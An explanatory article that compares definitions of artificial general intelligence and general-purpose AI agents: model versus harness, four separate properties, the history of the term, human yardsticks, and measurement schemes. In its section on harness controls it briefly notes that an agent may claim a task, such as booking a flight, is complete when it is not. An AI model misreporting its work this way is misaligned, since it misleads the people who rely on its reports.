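# Artificial general intelligence and general-purpose AI agents: how the two definitions differ

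## What do "AGI" and "general-purpose AI agent" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a human across the range of cognitive (mental rather than physical) tasks. A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, usually with software tools, on many kinds of task. Unlike "AGI", this term describes how a system works rather than how capable it is, so an agent that attempts many kinds of task and fails at most of them still qualifies. An agent as dependable as a competent adult across the range of cognitive tasks would come close to AGI.

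Neither term has an official definition. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says the term commonly means a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human abilities on the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but warns that definitions vary. There is also no agreed test for whether a system has reached AGI, according to IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional body. "Agent" is no more settled, despite several formal attempts to define it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, found that most definitions emphasize autonomy, goals and long, complex tasks, and declined to choose among them.

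### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI handles one task or one family of tasks. Neither a chess engine nor a translation system, for example, can apply what it has learned to the other's task. IEEE's overview contrasts narrow AI with AGI, which it describes as learning new skills efficiently and transferring knowledge between settings without retraining for each task.

A narrow AI system can be highly capable. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems into a grid, with narrow and general as the columns and levels of performance as the rows. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess engine Stockfish are in the narrow column at the highest level, which is for systems that outperform every human. ChatGPT, as it stood in 2023, is in the general column but only at the first of the five AI levels,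 "emerging", which means equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.

People often conflate the two dimensions, breadth and performance. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes nearly all current AI as narrow, which is hard to reconcile with a chatbot that translates, writes code and explains a tenancy agreement in one conversation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig, by contrast, argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could handle such a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth must come with performance, so a system that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet general in the sense that matters for AGI. Much of this disagreement arises because "general" sometimes means breadth alone and sometimes breadth with reliable performance. It is simpler to use the word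 for breadth alone and assess performance separately.

### A model, a harness and an agent

A chatbot and an agent may use the same large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next). They differ in the software around the model.

On its own, a model takes in text, puts out text and stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, explains that a model has no memory between calls. The model can write a request to search the web, but another program, called the harness, has to run the search. Many people also call the harness a scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as harness. It credits an engineering series by Trivedy at the software company LangChain with popularising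 the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" in early 2026.

*Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to make the bank transfer that she emailed Alice about. The harness passes this request to the model along with a list of available tools. The request doesn't include the amount or the account, so a sensible model outputs a tool call to search the mailbox for messages to Alice. The harness runs the search and adds the email it finds to the text that the model will read next. This completes one pass through the loop of reading the situation, choosing an action and seeing the result.

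On the next pass, the model reads the request and the email and outputs a call to the bank's transfer function, with the sum and account number filled in. The harness executes the call and adds the bank's confirmation to the history. The model then reads the whole history again and outputs that the task is complete, which ends the loop. The user set the goal but did not choose any of the steps.

*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) lists four parts of a harness and describes what happens when each is missing. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot see or change anything outside its own text. Without something to manage what the model reads at each step, old results pile up and obscure the useful information. Without controls, meaning limits or checks that work even if the model does not follow instructions, nobody can tell whether the system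 did what it reports. Controls are the most debatable requirement for an agent, because most people would consider a system with the other three parts an agent, though a reckless one. Macedo calls such a system a demo without guarantee.

The worry behind that fourth part is real, though, because an agent can report that it finished a task when it didn't. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say the flight is booked, but what counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. Unlike a chatbot's answer, which is the product itself, an agent's final message only describes the result.

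An agent combines a model with a harness, so its abilities depend on both. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, agents explore unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Anyone asking how capable an AI is, or whether it is AGI, therefore has to specify whether they mean a model or a model in a particular harness.

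An agent is general-purpose if it takes on a wide range of tasks. It normally runs on a general-purpose AI model, which is one that can be used for many tasks whether or not it acts on its own, and the harness gives the model tools for more than one kind of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Manus, an agent that searches the web, develops software and makes online purchases. *Sapien* lists the commercial assistants Muse and Gemini Spark, along with the open-source OpenClaw and Hermes. A customer-service agent that only handles refunds is not general-purpose, even though it runs on the same loop and may use the same model.

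### Four properties that vary separately

Generality is how many different kinds of task a system can do. Performance is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it succeeds across repeated runs and changes in wording and conditions, and how bad its failures are. Autonomy is how far it works without human direction or approval.

Performance and reliability are the easiest pair to confuse. Suppose two agents each complete 80 out of 100 office tasks. The first fails the same 20 tasks every time, while the second can fail any task, about one time in five. Their average scores are the same, but a manager soon learns which 20 tasks not to give the first agent and has to check everything the second one does. Real agents show both patterns. Anthropic's guide describes agents whose success rates vary by task, perhaps 90% on one and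 50% on another, and which can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

Generality depends partly on performance. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. A higher target makes the same system less general, so calling an AI general means little without a stated target.

Autonomy is a matter of degree, and definitions of "agent" differ in how much they require. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reserves the word for AI that plans, adapts and acts with little to no human oversight. Read strictly, this definition would exclude an assistant that asks permission before every bank transfer. But such an assistant still works out what to do next and does it once the user agrees, so it seems more natural to call it an agent with low autonomy.

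Three imagined systems show how far the properties can come apart.

| System | Generality | Performance | Reliability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that answers anything but takes no action | High | Strong on some subjects, weak on others | Varies with subject and wording | Very low: a person carries out every step |
| An office agent that tries any computer task and fails one in five | High | Good when it succeeds | Low | High: it plans and acts alone |
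| A driverless car | Very low: it only drives | As good as a careful driver | High on the roads it can handle | High: nobody is at the wheel |

The car does well in every column except generality, and nobody would call it AGI. It is an agent because it pursues a destination through a long series of choices, but it is a narrow one. The chatbot has breadth but does not act. Better answers would raise its performance without bringing it any closer to being an agent. A harness with the right tools, however, could make it one in an afternoon, with no change to the model.

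Only the office agent is a general-purpose agent. It qualifies despite its failure rate, but it fails too often to stand in for an employee. Given 20 tasks in a day, it will get about four wrong, and if it doesn't report its failures, somebody has to check all 20 tasks to find them. If it failed no more often or more seriously than a competent adult, across the same range of tasks and without an added supervisor, it would look a lot like what most people mean by AGI.

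### Where the term AGI came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" was in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. It warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast to control. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. Such systems did not have to be conscious or copy the brain, as long as they could replace human brains in this kind of work.

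Running a factory and flying a plane are jobs for an agent. Gubrud did not separate how capable the system is from whether it acts. There was little reason to at the time, because a capable AI that could not act would have had no military use.

Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and others later arrived at it independently. In about 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, with the working title "Real AI", on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought the title too provocative because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense", as he put it in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the research institute MIRI. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, date the popularising of the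 term to 2001. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

One rival term was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used for roughly the same idea. Goertzel gives two objections to it in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. First, its opposite is "weak AI", an odd label for a program that plays chess as well as Deep Blue. Second, philosophers already used "strong AI" in John Searle's sense, for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, which is a separate question from how many tasks it can do. Goertzel was not fully satisfied with "general" either, since no real intelligence is good at everything. He settled for saying that some systems are more general than others.

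For some years, the term "AGI" was confined to a small community outside mainstream AI research. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser quotes Goertzel recalling that people who talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s were seen as cranks. Companies then adopted the term. A magazine feature republished by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis hesitating mid-sentence before saying "AGI" on a San Francisco stage in August 2010. OpenAI's 2018 charter used the term and tied it to economically valuable work, and several other developers have since declared AGI their aim.

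The meaning of AGI loosened as its audience grew. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are really asking whether a machine is conscious. When Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI announced AGI's arrival in September 2026, neither specified a definition. The press has also begun to include agency in the term's meaning. KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026), the announcement of a radio programme, contrasts AI that finds a recipe, summarises a contract or explains how a car works with AGI that writes the recipe, drafts the contract autonomously and drives the car. An ordinary chatbot can already do everything on the first list, so the contrast is mostly between answering and acting, rather than between narrow and general AI.

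## Why compare AI with an average human adult, and not with an expert?

People are the standard example of general intelligence, so an AI that can do what an ordinary adult can do has a good claim to be generally intelligent. Requiring expert ability in every field would be odd, because almost no person would then count as generally intelligent. Comparing AI with experts is better for predicting whether it could take over people's jobs, because skilled jobs require abilities that the average adult lacks.

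Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI and later co-founded DeepMind, sets the lowest of the common standards. In the podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (Google DeepMind, 2025), he defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.

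Other definitions compare AI with skilled people. Morris and colleagues compare an AI only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Their "Competent AGI" must reach the median of such people on most cognitive tasks. METR uses "AGI" for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last for months. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets a higher standard in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes "full" AGI as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts.

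OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but does not specify what kind of person the systems must outperform.

| Yardstick | Who uses it | Could one person meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | Legg, for "minimal AGI" | Roughly, since it covers only what people can typically do |
| Well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues; Burnell and colleagues use a similar group | A few people, if they are strong in every area |
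| Median skilled worker | Morris and colleagues, for "Competent AGI" | No: nobody has trained in most skills |
| Top expert in every field | Aguirre, for "full" AGI; METR is close | No, as Aguirre acknowledges |
| Most economically valuable work | OpenAI | No: nobody can do most jobs, let alone do them better than the people who hold them |

Of the five standards, only the average adult and the well-educated adult describe a person who could exist. The other three compare a single AI with a whole workforce.

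### The case for the average adult

Legg chose the typical person as the standard because a lower or much higher one seems wrong. An AI below that level fails at things we expect people to do, while a much higher standard would require things that many people cannot do. We consider those people generally intelligent, so an AI that matches them should count as generally intelligent too.

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a forum essay, explains how definitions of AGI end up too demanding. Because people vary enormously, "anything a human can do" includes anything that the best physicist, the best novelist and the best negotiator can do, even though the phrase sounds like a requirement for normal ability. No one person can do all of that, so the definition excludes every known example of general intelligence. The essay would call a system with such abilities superintelligent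 and keep "AGI" for something closer to ordinary people.

One reader of the essay objected that people had spent years reading that AGI might be catastrophically dangerous, and had not been picturing a machine with the abilities of an average person. The essayist replied that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence. That is partly right, but the early history of the term doesn't support a comparison with the average adult either. Gubrud's examples in 1997 included piloting an airplane and analysing intelligence data, which are jobs for trained people.

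In 2023, Legg remarked that some people set the standard for AGI so high that most humans wouldn't meet it. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that Legg was lowering the basketball rim from ten feet to seven. People are bad at multiplying large numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was only better than the average person. Marcus thinks an AGI should be at least as dependable at arithmetic as a calculator.

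This is a good argument about what to demand from a product, but a weaker one about general intelligence, because a person who can't multiply large numbers in their head is still generally intelligent. Marcus's own definition requires resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", again without specifying which human. He also co-wrote the well-educated-adult definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's commentary from September 2026, criticises him for turning from that definition to a list of ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence.

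Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, go furthest in arguing for comparing AI with ordinary people. According to a University of California article by Erika Johnson about their work, they conclude that current language models have general intelligence if individual people do. They think it unfair to require a machine to be free of error or able to do every cognitive task, because no individual meets that standard. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to them, objects that they move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. The objection matters because someone could accept that a chatbot has a form of general intelligence and still deny that it can do everything an ordinary adult can.

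### Employers hire specialists

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd replies that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting. Employers choose people who specialise in the job, so an AI has to compete with specialists. Todd cares about this because an AI that could do almost everything people do might act less like a tool and more like an expansion of the workforce, with much larger effects on the economy.

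The average adult is a poor standard for any skill that most people never learn. The average adult speaks no Polish, for instance, so an AI that knew ten words of Polish would be above average. Legg avoids this problem by counting only what people can typically do, but his standard is then of little use for comparing AI with translators, surgeons or tax lawyers.

Todd's standard has the opposite weakness. It requires an AI to match the median accountant, the median translator and the median lawyer, whereas an accountancy firm hires someone who is good at accounting and doesn't care whether they can also translate Polish. The standard is therefore a sensible test of whether AI could replace a workforce, but a strange test of whether an AI is as capable as a person.

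A commenter on the forum essay suggests, as a compromise, comparing AI with a median person who has had a month's training in the task. Most people don't know the rules of chess, but a month would be enough to make many of them passable players. This standard is based on the ability to learn, which people share, instead of the particular skills they have. A month is far too short to learn surgery or law, though, so anyone interested in those jobs would still need Todd's standard.

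OpenAI's charter extends the employer's view to the whole economy. Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, had earlier proposed a similar "employment test". MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes his proposal to judge machines by whether they can do the jobs people are paid for, instead of by the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. The charter is stricter in one respect, because systems must outperform people, not just match them. It is also lenient, because they must do so only at "most" economically valuable work, and could be hopeless at a large minority of it.

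Morris and colleagues see two problems with an economic definition. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. Economic value also seems to require deployment, so a law that kept AI out of medicine could delay "AGI" without changing what any AI can do. Another problem is that the mix of economically valuable work changes as AI improves. If AI made translation almost free, translation would become a smaller part of that work, and more of what remained would be work that AI does badly. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new OpenAI principles that are less about AGI than the company's charter was.

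### Does a "human level" exist?

Aguirre raises two objections to the idea of human-level AI. First, people differ so much at any kind of cognitive work that there is no single human level. Second, intelligence has many dimensions, so even if we could define a human level for each one, an AI would be far above it in some and well below it in others.

Aguirre's alternative is a scale of general-purpose AI. A human-competitive system performs tasks at an average human level. An expert-competitive system performs most tasks at an expert level, with significant but limited autonomy. Full AGI autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, and superintelligence far exceeds that. The scale is more informative than a single threshold, but it still relies on a human baseline. In his table, Aguirre compares human-competitive AI with the average human, but in his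 main text he compares it with a typical professional, who is usually much better at the work than the average person.

Variation between people does not rule out a comparison with the average adult. Heights vary too, and the average height is still a useful number. Burnell and colleagues give people and AI systems the same tests and work out what percentage of the people each system outperforms. They can then report, for example, that a system outperforms half of the sample at reasoning, or 99%. Because people vary, a definition has to specify a point on the distribution, which is easy enough to do.

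The second objection is harder to answer. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that a single scale of intelligence ranks narrow AI below people, even though narrow AI does some tasks better. Naming a percentile doesn't solve this, because a system may be at the 99th percentile in one ability and the 10th in another. A definition must also specify how many abilities have to reach the chosen percentile.

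The average-adult standard is supposed to avoid excluding most adults, but it would still exclude them if it had to be met in every ability. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. If these were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. The true share is much higher, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it must still be less than half. This pattern in test scores is the basis of what psychologists call general intelligence, an older definition that the AGI debate has largely ignored, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out.

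Legg's version has a milder form of the problem. He would disqualify an AI that failed at even one thing people can typically do. Suppose 95% of adults can do each of 100 everyday tasks. If failures on different tasks were unrelated, fewer than 1% of adults could do all 100. It would be fairer to allow an AI about as many gaps as an ordinary person has, as long as its gaps are no more serious.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) rejects any human standard because people aren't general either. It argues that evolution fitted people for a limited range of tasks, and that they don't notice the tasks outside that range. Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it's not difficult to write a program that plays far better. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have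 replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right that people aren't general in any absolute sense, but the comparison doesn't require them to be. Legg wanted a name for AI that was "general to the extent that people's intelligence is general", and a limited range of abilities can still be a target. Their better point is that a field that aims only to copy people may neglect building systems that do useful things no person can do.

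### Tools, time and physical tasks

A reader of Todd's essay points out that human ability varies by orders of magnitude with the tools and time available. A mathematician can do far more with a pencil than without one, and far more again with mathematical software. The standard "as good as a person" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which tools and how much time the person has.

Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the AI. That is fair, but it can change what a test measures. A history quiz no longer tests memory if both sides can search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of tools, and describe some of them as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. For example, an AI with poor recall can look facts up, and one that can't form lasting memories can reread a huge record of past work. They argue that this rereading takes a lot of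 computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

Which tools a test should allow depends on the claim. A test of an AI's memory should exclude search engines, while a test of whether it can do an accountant's work should let both the AI and the accountant use a spreadsheet.

Speed raises a similar issue. Hendrycks and colleagues include it among their ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. They note, however, that an assistant that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

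Most definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks. Morris and colleagues say that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. Chen and colleagues defend leaving it out by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Some older tests did require a body. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed sending a machine into an unfamiliar kitchen to make coffee, and Goertzel proposed enrolling a robot at a university to see if it could earn a degree.

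The Hawking example shows that a mind doesn't need working hands to be generally intelligent. But most adults can make coffee, so a definition that excludes physical tasks should compare AI only with an average adult's cognitive abilities. OpenAI's charter is unclear about whether physical tasks count, because much economically valuable work is physical. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include them, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021.

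### What "adult" adds

A gifted twelve-year-old may beat most adults on a reasoning test, but few people would leave a twelve-year-old to run an office for two weeks. We expect adults to be able to manage things over time, which a short test hardly measures.

Learning on the job is a large part of the comparison with an average adult. Legg notes that new employees aren't expected to know everything when they start, but they have to learn the work over the following months. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI that can't do this to a person with amnesia, who has to relearn the context in every conversation. Such a system could score 90% by doing well in all their other areas, but they would still regard it as badly impaired.

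Adults also start and stop work without a prompt. Burnell and colleagues include some of the abilities this requires, such as planning, resisting unhelpful impulses and "prospective memory" (remembering to do something at the right moment). However, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, notes that the well-educated-adult definition does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

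Chen and colleagues do not think autonomy makes a system more intelligent. That seems right if autonomy means permission to act, since an employee doesn't become less capable when a manager has to approve every purchase. But noticing that a supplier hasn't replied and that somebody should call them is an ability we expect adults to have.

### One system judged by each yardstick

Imagine an AI that wins gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, and completes most office tasks that take less than a day, but can't manage a two-week errand. Asked to get a bathroom redecorated, it collects three quotes and books a decorator, but it doesn't notice when the decorator fails to turn up, and it doesn't call anyone else. In early 2026, Todd used a similar errand as an example of something AI still did worse than almost everyone.

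| Yardstick | Is it AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | No | Most adults could manage the errand |
| Well-educated adult | Probably not | It would lose marks if it forgot the booking, but perhaps not if it remembered and simply failed to act |
| Median skilled worker | Possibly | It needs to match skilled people on most cognitive tasks, not all |
| Top expert in every field | No | It can't run a long project, and a school contest doesn't show that it can do original research |
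| Most economically valuable work | Probably not | Much paid work takes weeks, and somebody would have to keep restarting it |

How many tasks a definition requires can matter more than whom it compares the AI with. A system that fails Legg's comparison with an average adult might still pass Morris and colleagues' comparison with skilled workers, even though the second sounds harder. Legg requires success at everything people can typically do, while Morris and colleagues require it only on most tasks.

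Even if the AI were allowed a few gaps, as ordinary people have, it would still fail the comparison with an average adult, because it can't do anything that takes more than a few days, including planning a wedding or preparing a tax return. It might also fail the comparison with skilled workers if the list of tasks included enough long projects. Chen and colleagues would judge it most generously, since they treat olympiad medals as expert-level evidence of general intelligence and don't expect anyone to be able to do everything.

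It would be worth giving the system a calendar with reminders before judging it, because most people would use one for the same errand. If it then called another decorator, the missing tool would have been its only problem. If it still did nothing when the reminder appeared, it would lack an ability that almost every adult has.

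## How do researchers measure whether an AI is general enough?

To measure generality, researchers have to choose a set of tasks, decide how much each task counts and set a pass mark. They disagree about all three choices, so an AI can do well on one measure and badly on another. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes adding up an agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate. Morris and colleagues compare AI with skilled adults, and Hendrycks and colleagues average its scores for ten mental abilities. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, focuses on how efficiently a system learns something new.

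### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express this mathematically. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up and gets a reward whenever it is right. The best policy for fair coins is to always guess one head, but if the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Almost any game, problem or test would fit this format.

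The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted total of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into a choice of next action |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward |
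| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, between 0 and 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of agent π |

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight to favour agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one-millionth. Intelligence tests also favour simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

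A narrow system scores badly however good it is at its one task. Legg and Hutter use the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. It would earn a very high reward at chess, but chess is just one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would get a higher total score, because it would learn a little in a huge number of environments.

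The formula treats intelligence as a property of an agent. Legg and Hutter accept that something might be intelligent without pursuing any goal, but nobody could then observe its intelligence, and it would have no practical consequences. However, they define "agent" broadly enough to include a chatbot, whose replies count as actions, and a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. Their definition therefore doesn't require an AGI to be an agent in the everyday sense of a system that books flights or makes bank transfers.

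Nobody can calculate an AI's exact score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes an environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. There is also no pass mark for AGI. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical perfect agent that no computer could run.

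The weights are more controversial than the rest of the formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations is sensible when trying to work out what is true, but it doesn't follow that simple environments matter more. Being able to work in an accounts department would add almost nothing to an agent's score, because describing the department would take far more bits than describing noughts and crosses.

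The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable choice. But even ten extra bits would cut an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

### Ranking AI against skilled adults

Legg later co-wrote "Levels of AGI" with Morris and others. Its method, which is much easier to apply, rates systems by the percentage of skilled adults they outperform. The examples below come from the paper and date from 2023.

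| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
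| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; this would be superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it may be much better at some of them. In September 2023, they judged chatbots competent at short essays and simple coding, but rated them "Emerging AGI" because they were below competent at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. To count as general, a system must also manage metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

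Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say what share of them a system has to pass, so the grid is not yet a test. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are inconsistent too. They also doubt that any fixed list could be complete, and suggest a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This is reasonable, but it leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how to rate a system. If an AI matched the median skilled adult on 85 tasks out of 100, it would be Competent AGI with a pass mark of 80 but only Emerging AGI with a pass mark of 90.

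Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from these levels, on a scale from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. They argue that greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people still decide how much to allow. For example, a driving instructor might want an ordinary car even if driverless cars were widespread. Separate scales are also better for judging risk, because a very capable system that only gives advice poses different dangers from one that acts alone.

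In Google DeepMind's follow-up, Burnell and colleagues fill in some of the missing detail with tests of ten mental faculties. They argue that existing tests don't cover the full range of human thinking and rarely make a sound comparison with people. *Gubernaut* (2026), a paper about an add-on controller for AI agents, notes that evaluators also use questions the AI's developers haven't seen as a safeguard.

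### Averaging ten mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed it over about a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, so an AI that matched a well-educated adult in all ten would score 100%.

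| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
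| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

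These scores date from October 2025 and are now out of date as a guide to the best AI. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a score for a newer model. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that because this approach takes its abilities from an existing theory, a developer can't quietly drop the areas in which its system is weak. The definition also describes kinds of task instead of relying on a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. However, different evaluators may reach different scores. AI companies may also train their models on questions that closely resemble the tests, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions.

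A high score doesn't show that an AI can cope with unfamiliar conditions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition measures how many areas a system covers, which is different from how well it handles new situations. The scoring adds to this problem by giving little weight to adaptation, the skill of working out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback about which guesses are right. Adaptation is worth one point out of 100, while knowledge of history is worth two. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, and an AI could reach 99% without it.

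Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Other ways of dividing up the mind could be reasonable too. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), which models mathematically how AI might affect human thinking, reduces the ten abilities to two: reasoning in new situations and accumulated knowledge. If an AGI score weighted those two equally, adaptation would count for much more than one point.

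### What an average can hide

If an AI scores 100% in nine abilities and 0% in a tenth, its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0% because one of the scores is zero.

| Score in the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% |

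Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a total can mislead in this way. They compare the mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, and recommend publishing an AI's full profile of scores alongside its total. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. Improving the weakest ability from 0% to 1% can raise the overall score from 0% to 63%.

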